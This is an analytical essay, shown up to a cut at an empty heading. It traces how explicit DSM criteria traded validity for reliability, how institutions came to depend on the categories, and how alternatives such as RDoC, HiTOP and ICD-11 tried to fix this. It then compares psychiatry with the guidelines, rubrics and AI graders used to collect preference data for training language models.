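The DSM-III task force did not think it was choosing between reliability and validity. In *Clinical criteria for psychiatric diagnosis and DSM-III*, Spitzer, Endicott and Robins had predicted in 1975 that explicit criteria would improve both. Donald Klein, another member of the task force, defended its priorities in the exchange with Carroll, calling the accusation that it had focused on reliability rather than validity "perfectly correct if completely misleading". Like Spitzer and Fleiss, he thought that an unreliable diagnosis could not be valid. He also said that the task force had very little outside evidence to use in the 1970s. Carroll replied that some had been available and that DSM-III was "a data-free exercise".

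Carroll exaggerated, since the St. Louis group had family and follow-up studies for several disorders. But Klein is right that most diagnoses had no such studies, so the task force had no demonstrated validity to give up for them. According to *Advancing DSM*, each psychiatrist previously had a private set of criteria, which made communication between them about diagnosis "largely a sham".

Defenders often go further and claim that research on validity would have been impossible without DSM-III. Mayes and Horwitz partly support this. Under the first two editions, one team could not replicate another's large study because the two might select quite different patients. After 1980, researchers in different cities could recruit patients by the same rules, and during the 1980s the National Institute of Mental Health's research budget grew by 84%, to $484 million a year.

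But researchers already had explicit criteria. Robins and Guze tested the validity of schizophrenia in 1970, and the Feighner criteria and the Research Diagnostic Criteria were available before DSM-III. Scientists need a shared definition to study an illness, but ordinary clinicians, insurers and courts don't have to adopt it while the study is under way. The need for research justified writing criteria and trying several versions for each disorder, but it did not by itself justify putting one untested version for each into the official manual.

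The task force had left validation for later, but according to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*, early reports of better agreement helped promote the manual around the world while evidence of validity lagged behind. Ghaemi and Ruffalo do not blame the task force for starting with reliability, but they complain that the field "largely stopped at that step".

That complaint is too sweeping for schizophrenia, depression and bipolar disorder, which researchers have studied intensively for decades. It is much fairer for the personality disorders. In another exchange in Psychiatric Times, Ghaemi claims that essentially no studies had used the St. Louis methods to test seven of the 10 personality disorders in DSM-III, more than 30 years after they entered the manual.

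### Which version of the charge survives?

The evidence does not support the claim that DSM-III made psychiatric diagnosis as a whole less valid. Nobody has shown that the average DSM-II diagnosis predicted course, family history or response to treatment better than the average DSM-III diagnosis. For schizophrenia, DSM-III's narrower definition probably predicted them better. *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* credits DSM-III with a dramatic improvement in reliability, at least in research with structured interviews, and only warns against taking validity for granted.

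Some diagnoses did lose validity for the sake of agreement. The St. Louis group left lack of guilt out of antisocial personality disorder because they doubted that clinicians could agree on it, and the resulting diagnosis was less informative about the callousness researchers wanted to explain. The depression criteria are probably another example. Their authors removed the comparison between sadness and its cause partly for reliability, and some of the people included as a result have an outlook close to that of people who were never depressed. The reduced weight of Bleuler's signs in schizophrenia is a milder example, which DSM-IV partly corrected.

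In two of these cases, remorse and flat emotion, the authors attributed clinicians' disagreement to the feature itself. Better measurement later showed that much of it came from the lack of a good definition and training. If the authors had kept these features and worked on how to rate them, they might have gained agreement without giving up as much validity.

The best-supported charge against the profession is that it neglected validation, though the task force was not solely responsible. Spitzer's team had reason to postpone a test of validity that it could not yet perform. But its field trials measured only whether clinicians agreed, and did not compare the new criteria with any alternative. The trials included more than 12,000 patients. Even a modest study that diagnosed some of them by two or three rival definitions and followed them up could have shown which definition best predicted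 their outcomes.

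## Why were the criteria hard to revise, and what has psychiatry changed?

The psychiatrists who wrote the first operational criteria expected later research to correct those criteria. The St. Louis group called its definitions tentative, and the DSM-III task force thought validation would come once clinicians could agree on diagnoses. Yet DSM-5 still required five symptoms for major depression and still listed it separately from generalised anxiety disorder, despite weak evidence for a boundary between the two.

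The criteria were hard to revise partly because of reification, which means treating a working definition as if it were the thing defined. Hyman (2010), who directed the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) from 1996 to 2001, describes this in *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*. NIMH funds much of America's psychiatric research. Most of the researchers he dealt with knew that the DSM's categories were provisional, but in practice the categories determined which questions they could ask and perhaps, he thought, which ones they could imagine.

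### When the list becomes the illness

Suppose a man has felt hopeless for a month, sleeps badly, is always tired and can't concentrate. He has four of the nine symptoms of depression, one fewer than a diagnosis requires. Does he have depression that the criteria miss, or does he not have it?

Whether a man who doesn't meet the criteria for depression can still be depressed depends on how the criteria relate to the disorder. *DSM disorders and their criteria* (Kendler, 2017) distinguishes two views. On the "indexical" view, the criteria are fallible signs of a disorder, much as an electrocardiogram is a fallible sign of a heart attack, so he may still be depressed. On the "constitutive" view, having the disorder just means meeting the criteria, so he cannot be. Kendler calls the habit of reading the manual in the second way "diagnostic literalism".

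He has several arguments for the indexical view. DSM-III took its criteria from a larger pool of possible symptoms, and for major depression, some of the symptoms it left out seem to perform about as well as those it included. Psychiatrists also treat the items on most personality and symptom scales as indicators of something else. His best argument is that the opposing view has consequences hardly any psychiatrist accepts. If meeting the criteria were all there is to having a disorder, the criteria could never misdiagnose anybody, and a committee that revised the criteria for depression would be describing a different condition instead of describing depression better.

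Kendler attributes the spread of literalism partly to the manual's official status and to how much the profession had invested in it. The lack of a known bodily cause for psychiatric disorders also helped literalism spread. A cardiologist who doubts an electrocardiogram can order a blood test, but a psychiatrist who doubts the checklist has no comparable test to order.

Van Loo and Romeijn (2017), in *Measuring and defining*, reply that criteria can measure a disorder and help define it at the same time. Early thermometers measured heat and also helped scientists work out what temperature was. Eighteenth-century doctors defined and recognised angina by symptoms such as chest pain and collapse. Later doctors linked it to diseased coronary arteries, then identified the death of heart muscle as a separate condition. Doctors can now detect that condition in several independent ways. Van Loo and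 Romeijn think the understanding of depression could develop similarly.

They agree with Kendler that the criteria are tentative and that clinicians should look beyond them, so the practical disagreement is small. But doctors could correct the old definition of angina because they examined arteries and heart muscle as well as chest pain. If psychiatrists record only the symptoms on the list, they will have little evidence for correcting that list.

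Warnings in the manual did little to stop readers from taking its categories literally. The 2000 revision of DSM-IV cautioned that listing a condition such as pathological gambling did not mean that it met legal or other non-medical standards for a mental disorder, but Hyman doubted that many readers noticed. He wrote that a prosecutor or an insurer might dispute whether a particular gambler is ill, but would be much less likely to question whether pathological gamblers are a distinct class of people. A compulsive gambler who also drinks and smokes compulsively receives three diagnoses, and psychiatrists don't know whether he has three problems or one problem with self-control.

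### How institutions came to depend on the categories

Even a psychiatrist who rejected literalism had to use the DSM's categories, because insurers, regulators, funders and examiners all relied on them.

Insurance payments depended on a DSM diagnosis, so clinicians had to record one. *Clinical Utility as a Criterion for Revising Psychiatric Diagnoses* reports that some clinicians choose a diagnosis to get paid, to spare the patient stigma or because it fits their overall impression, without carefully checking the criteria. Counts of diagnoses in those records may therefore reflect billing as much as illness.

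Drug companies faced a different constraint. People with schizophrenia often have poor working memory and trouble controlling their thoughts, and these cognitive problems cause much of the disability that remains after drugs have reduced their hallucinations and delusions. DSM-IV's criteria did not mention them. In the late 1990s Hyman wondered why the industry wasn't trying to treat these problems, since it already had useful scientific leads. He found that the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs for particular conditions, regarded the DSM as the profession's consensus and held that it could not recognise cognitive symptoms as a target for treatment by itself. The agency changed its position only after a series of special meetings with NIMH, universities and companies.

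Hyman reports that the panels reviewing grant applications at NIMH almost always required DSM criteria. Journal editors and referees generally did too. Reviewers even judged mouse studies partly by how closely the animals' behaviour resembled a DSM disorder.

Hyman was alarmed to find that many genetics teams had received funding to collect only enough information about each person to make a DSM diagnosis. A well-known Scottish family shows what such a study could miss. Some of its members carry a rearrangement of chromosome 1 that researchers first linked to schizophrenia, but other carriers had schizoaffective disorder or recurrent major depression. A team that recorded only whether each relative had schizophrenia would have counted the depressed carriers as healthy and could not have discovered the mistake later.

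Trainees learned the categories too, and often memorised the criteria for certification exams. Boberg and colleagues suggest that DSM-III's success may also explain why few researchers have since tested whether clinicians agree on diagnoses in ordinary practice.

Together, these requirements made some kinds of evidence hard to collect. A researcher who suspects that depression and generalised anxiety are one condition needs to recruit everyone with symptoms of either, including people who fit neither diagnosis or both, and see whether patients form two distinct groups or many fall in between. But a reviewer asks which disorder she is studying. If she chooses depression and excludes patients with an anxiety disorder to keep her sample pure, she removes the people who could have shown that the boundary is artificial. Her results will add to the literature on depression as a separate illness,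 which makes the category look better established to the next reviewer.

Hyman's evidence for this mechanism is mostly his own experience as director, and he does not count how many proposals the panels rejected for ignoring the DSM. The requirements did not stop all contrary evidence, since researchers working under them produced the symptom surveys and genetic correlations that weakened the boundary between depression and anxiety. The requirements also had a good purpose, because common definitions let researchers combine results from different teams. Hyman credits DSM-III with ending the apparent difference in schizophrenia rates between Britain and the United States. The damage came from requiring the categories without encouraging researchers to collect data that could test them.

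Revising a definition also disrupts clinical work and research. *Clinical Utility as a Criterion for Revising Psychiatric Diagnoses* notes that clinicians must learn the new rule, developers must rewrite interviews and questionnaires, and researchers can no longer easily pool studies that used different versions. Hyman, who sat on the DSM-5 task force, thought its members faced a paradox. If they changed too much, they could destroy a shared language, but if they changed too little, they would entrench categories he considered badly flawed.

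DSM-IV's developers mainly compared new criteria with old ones or with clinicians' existing diagnoses. The field trial for antisocial personality disorder, for example, tested whether a simpler list of criteria identified the same people as the DSM-III-R list. This makes sense if the aim is to save clinicians time without changing the diagnosis. But if the old list identified the wrong people, a new list would pass the test by repeating the error, and a list that corrected it would do worse.

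In *Natural kinds, psychiatric classification and the history of the DSM*, Tsou (2016) argues that the categories became more entrenched with each edition because the manual's purely descriptive approach did not give researchers a system they could test and revise. This slightly overstates the case, since the committees removed much of the diagnostic hierarchy, restored remorse and ended the bereavement exception. They also dropped "identity disorder" from the main list of disorders in DSM-IV because no research supported it, even though 80% of child psychiatrists in one survey said they used the diagnosis for adolescents. Committees could change individual criteria, but it was much harder to question the use of separate categories.

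### Research without the categories

NIMH responded by letting researchers ignore the DSM. Shortly before Hyman's article appeared, it began the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a grid for planning research. Its rows are basic functions, such as responding to threat, seeking reward or remembering, and its columns are ways of studying them, from genes and brain circuits to behaviour and patients' own reports. For example, a team might recruit everyone who comes to an anxiety clinic, measure how strongly each person reacts to a threat, and see which symptoms go with a strong reaction, instead of comparing people who have panic disorder with healthy people.

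In April 2013, a few weeks before DSM-5 came out, NIMH's director, Thomas Insel, wrote that the manual's strength was its reliability and its weakness was a lack of validity. He announced that the institute would move its research away from DSM categories. Many people took this as a rejection of the manual, but in May he and the American Psychiatric Association's president-elect said in a joint statement that the DSM, along with the World Health Organization's ICD, still offered the best information available for diagnosing patients.

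Insel gave the DSM too much credit for reliability, given how poorly clinicians had agreed on major depression in the DSM-5 trials. Hyman was later harsher, writing in a 2015 essay for the European Philosophy of Science Association that the DSM system had been unable to achieve its central goal of high agreement, partly because clinicians must rely on patients to report their own symptoms.

RDoC gives clinicians no rules for making diagnoses, so it can't make them agree more. It also replaces one reliability problem with another, because a laboratory measure is useful for sorting patients only if the same person gets a similar result twice. Maxwell Elliott and colleagues pooled 90 experiments in 2020 and found that common measures of brain activity during a task had an average test-retest reliability of about 0.40. That is no better than many of the criticized psychiatric kappas, even though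 a brain scan looks more objective than an interview.

The aim was to improve validity, but the results so far are leads rather than diagnoses. Aftab's *The Future DSM* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) describes several that the association is now considering, though some did not begin with RDoC. One research consortium used brain recordings, scans, eye tracking and cognitive tests to sort people with psychosis into three "biotypes" that cut across schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Patients with low activity on one of the brain recordings may respond better to the drug clozapine, but other researchers still have to confirm this. Other research found that about a quarter of people with depression have reduced activity in brain regions that control thinking, and that these patients do poorly on standard antidepressants but benefit from cognitive behaviour therapy or magnetic stimulation of the brain.

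If these findings hold up, they would help clinicians choose a treatment, which the depression diagnosis mostly doesn't do. But Aftab quotes the association's own committee as writing that, apart from recent tests for Alzheimer's disease, no biological marker has been accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis. Bruce Cuthbert, who used to run RDoC, co-leads the committee's biomarker group, so hostility to the project doesn't explain this judgement. Freeing researchers from the DSM removed one obstacle to a better classification, but the difficulty of finding accurate biological markers has proved a larger one.

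### Scales instead of thresholds

Other researchers kept the symptoms and dropped the yes-or-no diagnosis. In 2017, a consortium introduced the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), which groups symptoms by how often they occur in the same people. Its lower levels contain narrow groups of symptoms and traits, and its higher levels include broad spectra such as "internalising", which covers most depression and anxiety. Within that spectrum, depression and generalised anxiety fall under "distress", while phobias and panic fall under "fear". A patient gets a score on each scale, so the man with four symptoms of depression scores slightly lower than someone with five, rather than falling outside the diagnosis.

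Scores should be more informative than categories because a threshold discards detail. If severity follows a bell curve and only the most severe 10% of people receive a diagnosis, the diagnosis correlates a little under 0.6 with severity, even if clinicians apply the threshold perfectly. Kristian Markon and colleagues tested this in 2011 by pooling 58 studies with nearly 60,000 participants. On average, continuous measures were 15% more reliable than categorical ones and 37% more valid, with validity judged by correlations with other measures.

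Better reliability can explain only a small part of that gain in validity. By the square-root formula, a 15% increase in reliability would by itself raise validity by about 7%. The rest presumably comes mostly from keeping distinctions that the threshold had erased. Scales seem to improve both reliability and validity, without the trade-off that critics found in DSM-III.

HiTOP improves the description of patients but does not identify causes. It still depends on symptoms, which can be misleading. Hyman compares psychiatric classification with biology before Darwin, when a naturalist might have grouped insects, birds and bats together because they all have wings. Similarly, two patients can have the same distress score from different causes, and statistics on symptoms alone won't separate them.

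Clinicians also have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to prescribe a drug. Doctors can make these decisions from a scale, as they do with blood pressure, but they chose the thresholds for treating blood pressure from long studies of who went on to have heart attacks and strokes. Nobody has done the equivalent work for most psychiatric scales, so a clinician who used HiTOP would need to borrow or invent a cutoff.

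### Matching a patient to a description

The psychologist Drew Westen proposed a method closer to how clinicians diagnosed before 1980. The clinician reads a paragraph describing a typical case and rates from 1 to 5 how well the patient matches it as a whole. A 4 or 5 counts as a diagnosis, and a 3 means the patient has important features of the disorder.

Westen's group based its descriptions of personality disorders on clinicians' detailed ratings of real patients, whereas a committee wrote DSM-II's. The group's rating scale also lets clinicians record a partial match, which DSM-II did not. In small studies by Westen and his colleagues, two clinicians' ratings of personality disorders correlated at roughly 0.7, and the ratings were related to patients' functioning about as strongly as symptom counts were. Clinicians also found the method easier to use.

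A correlation of 0.7 is encouraging for holistic judgments, but it isn't comparable with a kappa of 0.7. If one clinician always rated patients a point lower than another, their ratings would correlate perfectly, but a patient rated 4 by one and 3 by the other would get a diagnosis from only the first. American and British psychiatrists differed in a roughly similar way over schizophrenia. Prototype matching would need a test between groups of clinicians with different training, run by researchers other than its inventors, before anyone could say it solves the problem DSM-III was meant to solve.

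The method may change everyday practice less than it seems to, because some clinicians already choose diagnoses by overall impression.

### ICD-11 and the need for strict counts

The World Health Organization tried a compromise in ICD-11, the latest edition of its manual. For each disorder, the guidelines describe the essential features and explain how to distinguish it from ordinary experience and similar conditions. They generally avoid exact symptom counts and durations unless evidence supports them, which leaves more to the clinician's judgment. *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11*, an expert forum, reports a consensus that the organisation's focus on usefulness and worldwide applicability would make clinicians more likely to adopt the manual.

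If strict counting makes clinicians agree, looser guidelines should reduce agreement. *The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses* (Reed, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) tested the looser ICD-11 guidelines with adult patients in 13 countries. A companion paper on how useful clinicians found them, *Clinical utility of ICD-11 diagnostic guidelines for high-burden mental disorders* (Reed, Keeley and Rebello, 2018), reports that 339 clinicians assessed 1,806 patients at 28 mental health settings. The disorders included schizophrenia, mood disorders and anxiety disorders.

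Agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a milder, long-lasting form of depression, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder, so every diagnosis reached at least the level that the DSM-5 researchers called "good". Reed and colleagues concluded that the guidelines were more reliable than their ICD-10 equivalents had been in earlier studies.

However, as *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria* notes, both clinicians attended the same interview, so these kappas are not comparable with the 0.28 for depression in the DSM-5 trials, which used separate interviews. The 0.78 for Axis I from DSM-III's joint interviews is a fairer comparison, although that trial used broad diagnostic classes and hand-picked patients.

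The claim of progress since ICD-10 has the same weakness as the claims for DSM-III, because it compares results from different patients and clinicians. The trial also doesn't cleanly test the effect of counting symptoms, because ICD-11 still requires at least five of ten symptoms for a depressive episode, and at least two from a list, usually for a month, for schizophrenia. Many of the clinicians had presumably trained with stricter criteria and may have kept applying the old thresholds.

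Even so, the results suggest that when clinicians have the same information, a careful description of a disorder and its boundaries is enough for moderate to high agreement on many diagnoses, even without exact rules for everything.

The trial measured agreement rather than validity. ICD-11's largest attempt to improve validity was in personality disorders, where it replaced most of the traditional types with a single disorder that clinicians grade as mild, moderate or severe. They can then add descriptions of prominent traits and a "borderline pattern". This fits the evidence that personality problems vary by degree, but *The ICD-11 classification of personality disorders* raises the question of whether it will reduce reliability. The World Health Organization intended the guidelines to be sufficient without a standard interview, and a patient may show features of more than one level of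 severity, so one clinician could reasonably choose "mild" and another "moderate". That disagreement is less serious than choosing two unrelated disorders, but it would matter if treatment required a rating of at least "moderate".

### The 2026 plan for the DSM

The American Psychiatric Association published its own plans on January 28, 2026, in five papers by a committee that had started work in 2024. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes a manual in which a diagnosis would be one of four parts of an assessment. Aftab's article gives an example from the papers, a patient who has prolonged grief disorder and two other diagnoses:

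| Domain | What the clinician records | Example patient |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual factors | Social circumstances, development, other illnesses, functioning and quality of life | Low income, a job at risk, physical abuse in childhood, irritable bowel syndrome |
| Biological factors | Results from scans, genetics, blood or cognitive tests | An overactive amygdala, a brain region involved in fear |
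| Diagnoses | A broad category or a specific disorder, with severity | Prolonged grief disorder, PTSD with dissociative symptoms, alcohol use disorder |
| Transdiagnostic features | Problems that occur across many disorders | Anxiety |

The third domain could improve agreement. A clinician who knew only that a patient was psychotic could record "psychosis" and decide between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder later. Two clinicians would then agree on the broad category in many cases where they now disagree on the specific diagnosis. The fourth domain would let a clinician record anxiety in a depressed patient without adding a second disorder, which might remove some of the disagreements that lowered kappa in the DSM-5 trials. Both predictions are reasonable, but the association would have to test them.

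The biological domain is meant to improve validity but will be mostly empty at first. It could also easily mislead, as the example shows. Hyman noted that several anxiety disorders involve an overactive amygdala and that healthy people with anxious personalities show a similar pattern, so the scan would do little to confirm any of the patient's three diagnoses. Genetic scores have a similar limitation. According to the committee, people in the top tenth for genetic risk of schizophrenia have 2.3 times the usual odds of the diagnosis. Since only about 1% of people develop schizophrenia, roughly 98% of that group will never develop it.

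A blood test for inflammation looks more practical. About 27% of people with depression have raised levels of C-reactive protein, and they seem to do better on certain other antidepressants than on the standard ones. If further trials confirm this, the test would help predict which antidepressants will work better for a patient, which the five-symptom rule cannot do.

These changes are still only proposed. The committee has suggested changing "Statistical" in the title to "Scientific". But according to WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*, an NPR report from the day of publication, the association had not settled on a name or set a strict timeline. It was inviting comments from clinicians and from people with psychiatric conditions, whom it also wants to involve as experts in the revision.

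The committee also wants the manual to become an online "living document" with regular updates instead of a new edition every 15 years or so. This would make it easier to correct a bad criterion, but it would not remove the problems that made revision hard, and researchers would have to keep track of which version each study had used. Hyman had already written in 2010 that the coming DSM-5 would be a living document, but nine years passed between its publication in 2013 and its first full text revision.

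Critics disagree about what the plan lacks. Ghaemi and Ruffalo, who think most DSM diagnoses are invalid, object that it overlooks the central problem of validity. Aftab welcomes much of it but calls the absence of a domain for psychological factors, such as personality traits and patterns of attachment, "an inexcusable oversight". He also thinks the committee's idea of dimensions is underdeveloped, because adding up symptoms does not show that they measure one thing or that this thing is distinct from similar ones. He would put HiTOP in the manual's appendix.

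Two of Aftab's other suggestions address reification more directly than the four domains do, and they would take much less work. He wants the manual to show how well researchers have validated each diagnosis, because a thoroughly studied disorder and a barely studied one now look equally established. He also wants it to include the origin of each threshold. For depression's five-symptom threshold, he quotes Spitzer's explanation that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much." A resident who read that beside the criteria would find it harder to believe that a patient with four symptoms cannot be depressed, and a grant reviewer would have less reason to insist on five.

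## How far do guidelines for AI preference raters resemble diagnostic criteria?

AI developers also need many people to judge in the same way. They ask raters which of several responses is better, but "better" is at least as vague as DSM-II's "anxious over-concern", so they write guidelines that explain what to look for.

### How a rater's choice trains a model

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company made InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow users' instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters. They first wrote example responses, which the company used to train an initial version of the model. The preference work then had five steps:

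1. OpenAI took a prompt, usually one that a customer had typed into its website.
2. The model wrote between four and nine candidate responses.
3. A rater ranked them from best to worst, following written guidelines. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.
4. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score that predicted the rater's choices.
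5. The first model wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the first model to earn higher scores.

In step 4, the difference between two scores predicts how often raters will prefer response A to response B:

probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Two responses with equal scores should each win half the time. A response that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%.

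OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model. The reward model then replaced the raters in the final training step, which used about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. Any mistake the reward model learned from the rankings therefore affects what the language model learns.

### The instructions of 2022

OpenAI asked its raters to judge whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless, and listed examples of each. A helpful response, for instance, answers the question the user meant to ask and doesn't ramble. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness. But raters could prefer a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes weren't high, as they are with medical advice. In borderline cases, raters had to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.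 Raters didn't have to count how many criteria a response met, so the guidelines were closer to ICD-11's descriptions than to DSM-III's checklists.

Those instructions applied to the final evaluation. When OpenAI collected the training data, it told raters to put helpfulness first. It therefore trained the model on one definition of "better" and tested it on another, and raters could have agreed perfectly with each other under both.

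Raters also answered yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it contained made-up information. OpenAI at first asked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the text. It replaced the question with ones about more specific things, such as violent content or insults to a protected group. The St. Louis psychiatrists had similarly left lack of guilt out of their criteria for antisocial personality disorder and kept acts that clinicians could verify. OpenAI lost less than the psychiatrists did, because its raters still considered harm when they ranked the responses.

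Anthropic gave its raters more freedom. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that the company expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are hard to formalise. Workers chatted with a model, saw two responses at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one, mostly by their own idea of what "helpful" meant. Anthropic did give them worked examples. In one, about introducing a new dog to a cat, it approved of a response that recommended a slow introduction and a safe space for each animal, and criticised one that invented a statistic about pet owners.

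OpenAI's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had not taken the company's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its workers about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor. If we treat each judgment as a choice between two responses in random order, and ignore ties, chance agreement is 50% and the three figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45, 0.55 and 0.26.

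All three figures are low compared with the 0.78 that DSM-III's developers reported for Axis I when two clinicians attended the same interview. The designs are comparable because two preference raters also read the same responses. By the labels of the DSM-5 field trials, though, the first two figures are "good" and the third is "questionable".

OpenAI's fuller instructions may have helped its raters agree, but the two papers can't show this, because the tasks differed and Anthropic compared workers with researchers rather than with each other. The companies also chose raters differently. OpenAI favoured candidates who agreed with its researchers, with a rough cutoff of 75%, while Anthropic looked at how well people wrote.

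Anthropic had a good reason not to select workers for agreement. When workers reviewed each other's conversations, those who had raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores because the better response was harder to identify. Selecting for agreement would have favoured workers who kept their conversations simple, much as the volunteer clinicians in the DSM-III trials may have picked patients who fitted the manual.

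### Rubrics and AI graders

Researchers have since moved towards rubrics, which split a broad judgment into separate criteria, much as DSM-III did for psychiatric diagnosis. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys this work. Increasingly, another AI model applies the criteria.

The first instructions for AI graders were sometimes as loose as those for human graders. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), researchers told a model that it was "an expert rater" and asked it to use its "overall judgement" about whether a response was harmful. They added a few questions to consider, such as whether the response would help someone commit a dangerous or illegal act. Anthropic had given its human workers very similar instructions two years earlier.

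A rubric leaves the grader much less to decide. *Autorubric* (2026) describes an experiment with 402 prompts. Experts had prepared an average of about seven yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and an AI grader checked each response against them. The resulting score, from 0 to 1, served as the reward for training a small language model, and no human compared responses during the training.

The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the training data, then declined. On 81 prompts kept aside for testing, the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. The model improved most on style, phrasing and format, and still failed some criteria about content and facts. The responses also became a third shorter, even though a checklist could encourage padding.

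These rubrics differ from diagnostic criteria because each prompt in the experiment had its own list, whereas clinicians check every patient with suspected depression for the same nine symptoms. If a user asks for the boiling point of ethanol, for example, the rubric can require the correct number. Having an expert write a list for every prompt is expensive, so researchers are also trying to get models to write the rubrics, as in *RubricArmor* (2026).

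An AI judge can apply a rule consistently, but developers still have to decide whose judgment it should reproduce. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes safety checks for mental-health chatbots based on clinicians' judgments. On one check, the AI judge missed 2 of 13 relevant cases (15.4%) against the researchers' main set of labels, and 1 of 18 (5.6%) against a second rater's labels. These are too few cases to estimate the judge's error rate well. But the judge's answers were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came from the labels, which differed even in how many cases the check should have caught.

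Two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, as are two clinicians who trained under the same teacher. A model grader's consistency therefore doesn't count as agreement between independent raters.

Some companies also publish general descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI" method, a model compares responses using written principles, so those principles also serve as rater guidelines.

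### Matching the parts

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) connect psychiatry's reliability problem with the rating of AI responses. They note that poor agreement between clinicians helped motivate the DSM, and cite kappas from the DSM-5 trials. They argue that if clinicians struggle to agree about patients they know well, nobody should expect high agreement about isolated AI text, and the three psychiatrists in their study did agree poorly. They use psychiatry to predict how much raters will agree, but don't examine what might be lost by using a checklist to make them agree.

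In *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, Shani and Stade (2025) apply familiar criticisms of the DSM to a different kind of data. They object, for example, to training depression-detection software on yes-or-no labels based on which internet forums people join. They do not discuss preference labels.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) describes annotation as four stages: defining a concept, turning it into an instrument, applying the instrument, and checking whether the results are reliable and valid. Psychiatric diagnosis fits the same stages, which gives a more general way to compare the two fields. The detailed parallels in the table are inferences from the two histories, not findings by any of these researchers.

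| Part | Psychiatric diagnosis | Preference annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | A disorder, such as depression | A good response, or one quality of it, such as helpfulness |
| Criteria | Symptoms with a required count, duration and exclusions | Guidelines, worked examples or a rubric |
| Rater training | Clinical training, sometimes practice with a structured interview | Screening tests, examples and answers from researchers |
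| Agreement | Usually kappa | Raw percentage, kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Reliance | Insurers, regulators, funders and journals | Reward models, evaluations and developers who reuse the data |

The two fields are most alike at the last of Harvey's stages, where both have relied on agreement. DSM-III's field trials tested only whether clinicians agreed. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications and interviewed 10 people with annotation experience, report that annotation teams often use agreement as their main sign of quality. They point out that raters can agree because they share a misunderstanding of the concept.

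They also separate five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. A clearer guideline can reduce ambiguity, as written criteria reduce criterion variance. It can't help a rater who lacks necessary information, such as whether the advice fixed the user's computer. Psychiatrists could address information variance by asking the patient more questions, but a rater usually has only the text.

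Developers do rely on existing preference labels, but they are less tied to them than psychiatry is to the DSM. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) report in *Value Imprint* that people had downloaded Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset at least 109,200 times and used it to train or fine-tune more than 156 models. When Anthropic reviewed its workers during the project, about 20 of them had produced some 80% of the data. A small group's idea of a helpful answer in 2022 has therefore influenced many later models. But developers can collect their own data, and no insurer or regulator requires them to use this dataset.

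Obi and colleagues also show what a shared codebook can achieve. To find out which human values appear in Anthropic's dataset, they drew up a list of values from the philosophy and ethics literature. Five researchers practised with the list and discussed it over several rounds. They then independently coded the same 200 texts and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, far above the kappas implied by the 2022 preference figures.

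The result shows that a small team can learn to apply a list of abstract categories consistently. The researchers only recorded which value a text expressed, so the result doesn't show that raters can agree on which response is better. Two people can agree that both responses are about seeking information but disagree about which one is more helpful. Raters who had the codebook but missed the team's discussions might also have agreed less.

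High agreement also doesn't show that these are the right categories. Another team might reasonably have merged the two most common, seeking information for a specific use (37% of 6,501 texts) and knowledge for personal enlightenment (31%).

### A checklist for "helpful"

Suppose a developer thinks its raters disagree too often about which response is more helpful. It replaces that question with five features that anyone can check and tells raters to choose the response that has more of them.

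A user writes that she has spilled coffee on her only good shirt and has a job interview in an hour. Response A tells her to rinse the stain with cold water, dab it with dish soap and use a hairdryer. Response B lists five methods, starting with an overnight soak in vinegar. It explains why vinegar works, warns that some fabrics may fade and offers to recommend a stain remover.

| Feature | Response A | Response B |
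|---|---|---|
| Addresses the topic of the question | Yes | Yes |
| Gives at least three steps or options | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why something works | No | Yes |
| Mentions a risk or limitation | No | Yes |
| Offers further help | No | Yes |
| Total | 2 | 5 |

Nearly every rater will now choose B, though A would get her shirt clean in time for the interview. Each of the five features is a plausible sign of a helpful response, and a rater making a broad judgment might have considered them all. But the checklist leaves out whether the advice is correct, whether the user can follow it in time, and whether she can find the useful part quickly. Raters used to judge these things, though inconsistently, but the checklist gives them no reason to.

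The developer could add a sixth feature, that the advice must suit the user's circumstances. Raters would then have to decide what suits her, and some of the old disagreement would return. The St. Louis group faced the same problem with remorse, and careful definition and training would probably be the better solution here too. A rubric written for this prompt could also require every suggested method to take less than an hour. This requirement is easy to check and covers what matters most here, but whoever writes the rubric has to think of including it.

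### When the guideline is the standard

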